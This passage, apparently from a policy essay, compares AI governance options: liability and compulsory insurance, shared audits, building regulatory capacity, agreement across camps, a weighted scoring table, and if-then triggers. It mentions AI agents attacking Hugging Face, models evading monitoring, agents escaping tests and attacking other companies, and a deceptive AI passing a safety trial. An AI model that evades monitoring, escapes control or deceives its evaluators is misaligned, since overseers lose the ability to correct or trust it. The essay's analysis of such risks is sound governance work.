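Both sides would also take on risks. If the project took chips and engineers from private developers, those developers might cut their safety work before their capability research. If politicians came to see the project as a way to beat China, they could order it to speed up, and the public would have paid for another competitor in the AI race. Successful public AI would increase the power of whoever controlled the government. A legal limit on the project's speed and an independent board would help, but a future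 legislature could remove both.

### Liability and compulsory insurance

Liability gives companies a reason to avoid harm by making them pay for it. David Sacks, quoted by Townhall, says that developers already face "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enable a truly damaging cyberattack. That may be enough incentive to prevent most accidents, but a company can't lose more than it owns. Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" if it couldn't pay for the harm it might cause.

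Suppose a company with assets of $50 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in damage, and a precaution costing $1 billion would halve that risk. The precaution would save society an expected $5 billion. It would save the company only 0.5% of $50 billion, or $250 million, so the company wouldn't pay for it. Now suppose the law requires $500 billion of insurance. If the premium reflects the risk, taking the precaution lowers it from $5 billion to $2.5 billion, saving the company more than the precaution costs.

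But insurance can make companies careless (moral hazard). If the insurer charged $5 billion whatever the company did, the company would save nothing by being careful. Trout argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh moral hazard. Insurers can adjust premiums, monitor customers, refuse cover, and make companies bear part of each loss. Some also pay for safety research or lobby for stricter rules. Other insurers have underpriced risks to win business, or rewarded customers for superficial compliance and for hiding information.

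Trout expects insurance to help least with small risks and product accidents, because customers already punish companies for those. He recommends requiring developers to insure only against catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude, preferably through one specialised insurer that they own together. A developer could not meet this requirement by insuring itself through its own subsidiary. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which he says did not fund the research.

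His proposal complements ordinary liability, which remains the better remedy for a rejected job applicant or a fraud victim. The single insurer could concern competition authorities, though. If the leading developers owned it and nobody could train a frontier model without its cover, they could keep out newcomers by refusing to insure them or charging them too much. The law would need to guarantee cover to any developer that met published standards.

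Insurance can't compensate anyone for extinction, and an insurer has no reason to set aside money for a disaster after which nobody could claim. Insurance could still reduce existential risk by making developers prevent smaller disasters with similar causes, such as an escaped model that damages a power grid.

### Shared audits and incident reports

Auditors who inspect a frontier model for loss of control could also check for unsafe advice and discrimination in the same inspection, using different tests. The public would learn more about present harms, and developers would pay for one inspection instead of several. But in Gan's model, faster racing between developers cancels part of any gain in safety, so audits work better when combined with a limit on the pace of development than as a substitute for it.

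Critics also doubt that the auditors are independent. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* (2026) reports that METR, the evaluator that investigated the attack on Hugging Face, gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic. It adds that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, Accenture, $1 billion over five years. Neither fact shows that an evaluator has softened a finding, but a company that chooses and pays its own auditor has influence over it. A regulator could instead collect a fee from every frontier developer and assign the auditors itself.

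In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (2026), Ramzanali and Lenhart propose that one agency handle safety testing, transparency, competition and data protection. They think laws aimed at a few frontier companies may be necessary but would not address the wider technology industry's market and social problems. Before a proposed safety rule took effect, a combined agency could notice that the rule would shut out a new company. But the agency could also neglect one of its duties for years without outsiders noticing, and if the industry captured it, protection against both present harms and existential risk would suffer. Separate budgets and public reports for each duty would reduce that danger.

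### Building capacity before heavier rules

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, would have governments avoid heavy regulation for now and prepare to regulate well if they need to. They start from four assumptions:

- AI that changes society as much as the Industrial Revolution did could arrive within ten years.
- Nobody knows what it will be able to do, or how best to manage it.
- Its military uses will make some government oversight unavoidable.
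- Governments need years to build the necessary expertise.

If these assumptions are right, a government that waits for clear evidence of danger will have to improvise. Winter and Bullock want governments to collect information from developers, protect whistleblowers, fund their own model testing, hire technical experts and help developers guard against theft. They would also give companies antitrust protection for sharing specific kinds of safety information, and add audits once reporting worked. The "radical" part is that they would spend almost without limit, because they think a 5% chance of improving such a transition would justify the cost.

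Most of these measures would barely burden developers. Winter and Bullock estimate that the Biden administration's proposed reporting rule would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. They also want regulators, rather than legislators, to define frontier models. California's vetoed SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the veto, DeepSeek had reportedly spent under $6 million on the final training run for the model behind its R1 reasoning system.

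Under Winter and Bullock's plan, people worried about existential risk would gain a government able to act quickly but would give up immediate limits on development. Consumer groups would keep most state laws, because Winter and Bullock oppose overriding them before Congress decides what should replace them. The plan otherwise does little for people whom AI harms today, since better information about frontier models doesn't compensate fraud victims.

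More government capacity could also mean more government abuse. For this reason, Winter and Bullock leave expanded emergency powers out of their plan. They point to the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic, in which they think officials used powers meant for foreign adversaries to punish a domestic company over a contract. They prefer to require officials to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders.

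It is harder to know when to stop preparing and start regulating. Winter and Bullock would regulate once it became clear that a risk was intolerable, but people disagree about when that happens. Their essay was published in April 2026. Three months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and even then Amodei and Sacks disagreed about whether new rules were needed. Without a trigger agreed in advance, a government could keep preparing until it was too late.

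### Agreeing on a policy but not on the reasons

Many of these policies could win support from people who disagree about which AI risk matters most. In *Bridging the gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas recommend an "incompletely theorized agreement", a term from constitutional law for a deal in which people support the same measure for different reasons. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is an example, because countries with different philosophies accepted the same list of rights.

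Stix and Maas would use such agreements when a disagreement is unlikely to end soon and a practical problem is urgent. They suggest rules on military AI, disinformation and the publication of research that criminals could misuse. A ban on manipulative surveillance, for example, could win support from people who want privacy now and from people who fear that a future regime could make its values permanent.

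Stix and Maas also argue that public division does harm. Scientists who opposed anti-missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s stayed united on specific goals and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting such systems. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled publicly in 2003 and, in their view, missed a chance to get politicians involved in developing the technology responsibly. These two cases, from different fields, illustrate the claim more than they prove it.

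Such agreements can fail in several ways. If the parties agree only that companies should develop AI "responsibly", regulators have nothing to enforce. If they settle on a policy too early, they may miss a better one that they would have found through further discussion. The agreement may also collapse when circumstances change, because the parties never decided when it should end. For example, both camps might support withholding a model that can break into hospital computer systems, then disagree once the hospitals have fixed their software, because only one side ever wanted the model released.

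An agreement is more likely to hold if both sides want the same details, but they can sometimes compromise when they don't. In incident reporting, consumer advocates want public reports, while security officials want to keep attack methods secret. Winter and Bullock propose that companies publish the less sensitive information and send the rest to a government agency, which would give each side most of what it wants. A decision to release a model's weights can't be split this way.

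### A worked comparison

When people disagree about priorities, a simple scoring exercise can show whether their disagreement affects the choice. Give each policy a score from −2 (much worse) to +2 (much better) on present harm, P, and on existential risk, E. Then choose a weight w between 0 and 1 for existential risk. The total is

wE + (1 − w)P.

The scores below are illustrative judgments, not measurements:

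| Policy | P | E | w = 0 | w = 0.25 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.75 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common speed limit | 0 | +2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Shared audits and incident reports | +1 | +1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Open release of frontier models | +1 | −2 | 1 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −1.25 | −2 |
| Merger of leading developers | −2 | +1 | −2 | −1.25 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |

The speed limit scores +2 on existential risk because it produces the largest reductions in Gan's model. It scores 0 on present harm because customers get more capacity but wait for better models. Audits help with both problems but leave developers free to race. Open release scores +1 on present harm, on the debatable assumption that cheaper, more independent access outweighs the extra fraud and abuse. The merger scores only +1 on existential risk because it reduces racing but makes it easier to seize power.

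Audits rank first or joint first when the weight, w, is at most 0.5, and they never rank below joint second, so people with very different priorities could support them. The speed limit beats audits only when w is above 0.5, but its score is positive whenever w is above zero. The other two policies have positive scores over narrower ranges, open release only when w is below one third and the merger only when w is above two thirds. Open release also falls from joint first to last as w rises.

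Changing the scores can matter as much as changing the weight. If the speed limit came with equal access for business customers, its score on present harm might rise to +1. It would then tie with audits at w = 0 and beat every other policy at any higher weight. If the leading companies wrote the limit to suit themselves, its score on present harm might fall to −1, and it would then beat audits only if w were above two thirds. Someone who agrees with Forethought that a merger would increase the overall danger might score the merger −1 on existential risk, which would make its total negative at every weight.

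### Irreversible choices and triggers

A weighted total treats a loss that a government can repair the same as one it can't. A regulator can lift a limit on the speed of AI development next year if it proves unnecessary, but can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. When two policies have similar scores, this is a reason to choose the one that a later government could undo. Delay can also cause irreversible losses, because some patients may die before a better model helps find a treatment.

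Rules can also become hard to reverse. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, recall that researchers in the 1950s studied dozens of kinds of nuclear reactor. By 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission had begun accepting only applications for "proven reactor concepts". Light-water reactors came to dominate worldwide, although experts at the time didn't consider them the most promising design for safety or efficiency. An AI law that required one particular safety method could likewise make it hard to switch to a better one.

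Bryan and Teodoridis therefore prefer liability for uncertain harms and would restrict AI in advance only where a harm is specific, foreseeable and preventable. They acknowledge a theoretical argument for more caution where harms are irreversible and likely to occur together. A government might then keep AI out of nuclear plants until it has proved controllable in less dangerous industries, although a deceptive AI could still pass such a trial.

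Triggers let a government start with a moderate rule and adjust it as evidence arrives. Winter and Bullock recommend "if-then commitments", which take effect only when a specified event occurs. For the policies above, they might look like this:

| If this happens | Then the regulator |
|---|---|
| An outside evaluator finds that a model evades monitoring | Stops the developer from using it to build a successor until the fault is fixed |
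| AI agents escape a test and attack another company's computers | Halves the research cap for every frontier developer |
| Evaluators find nearly all the faults that a separate team has planted in test models, for two years running | Raises the research cap |
| Newcomers wait longer than established developers for approval of similar models | Simplifies approval for newcomers |
| A developer repeatedly refuses customers that compete with it | Takes over decisions about access |

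A developer that would lose research time after a failed test has a reason not to look for faults, so these triggers need outside evaluators and protection for whistleblowers. California's SB 53 protects only employees responsible for dealing with catastrophic risk. Winter and Bullock want federal law to protect others too, even when they report a danger that isn't illegal.

Expiry dates force legislators to reconsider a rule, but a safety limit that lapsed might not be restored in time, since Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. One compromise would be to let the power to block newcomers expire unless Congress renews it, and to keep audit and incident-reporting requirements in force until Congress votes to end them.
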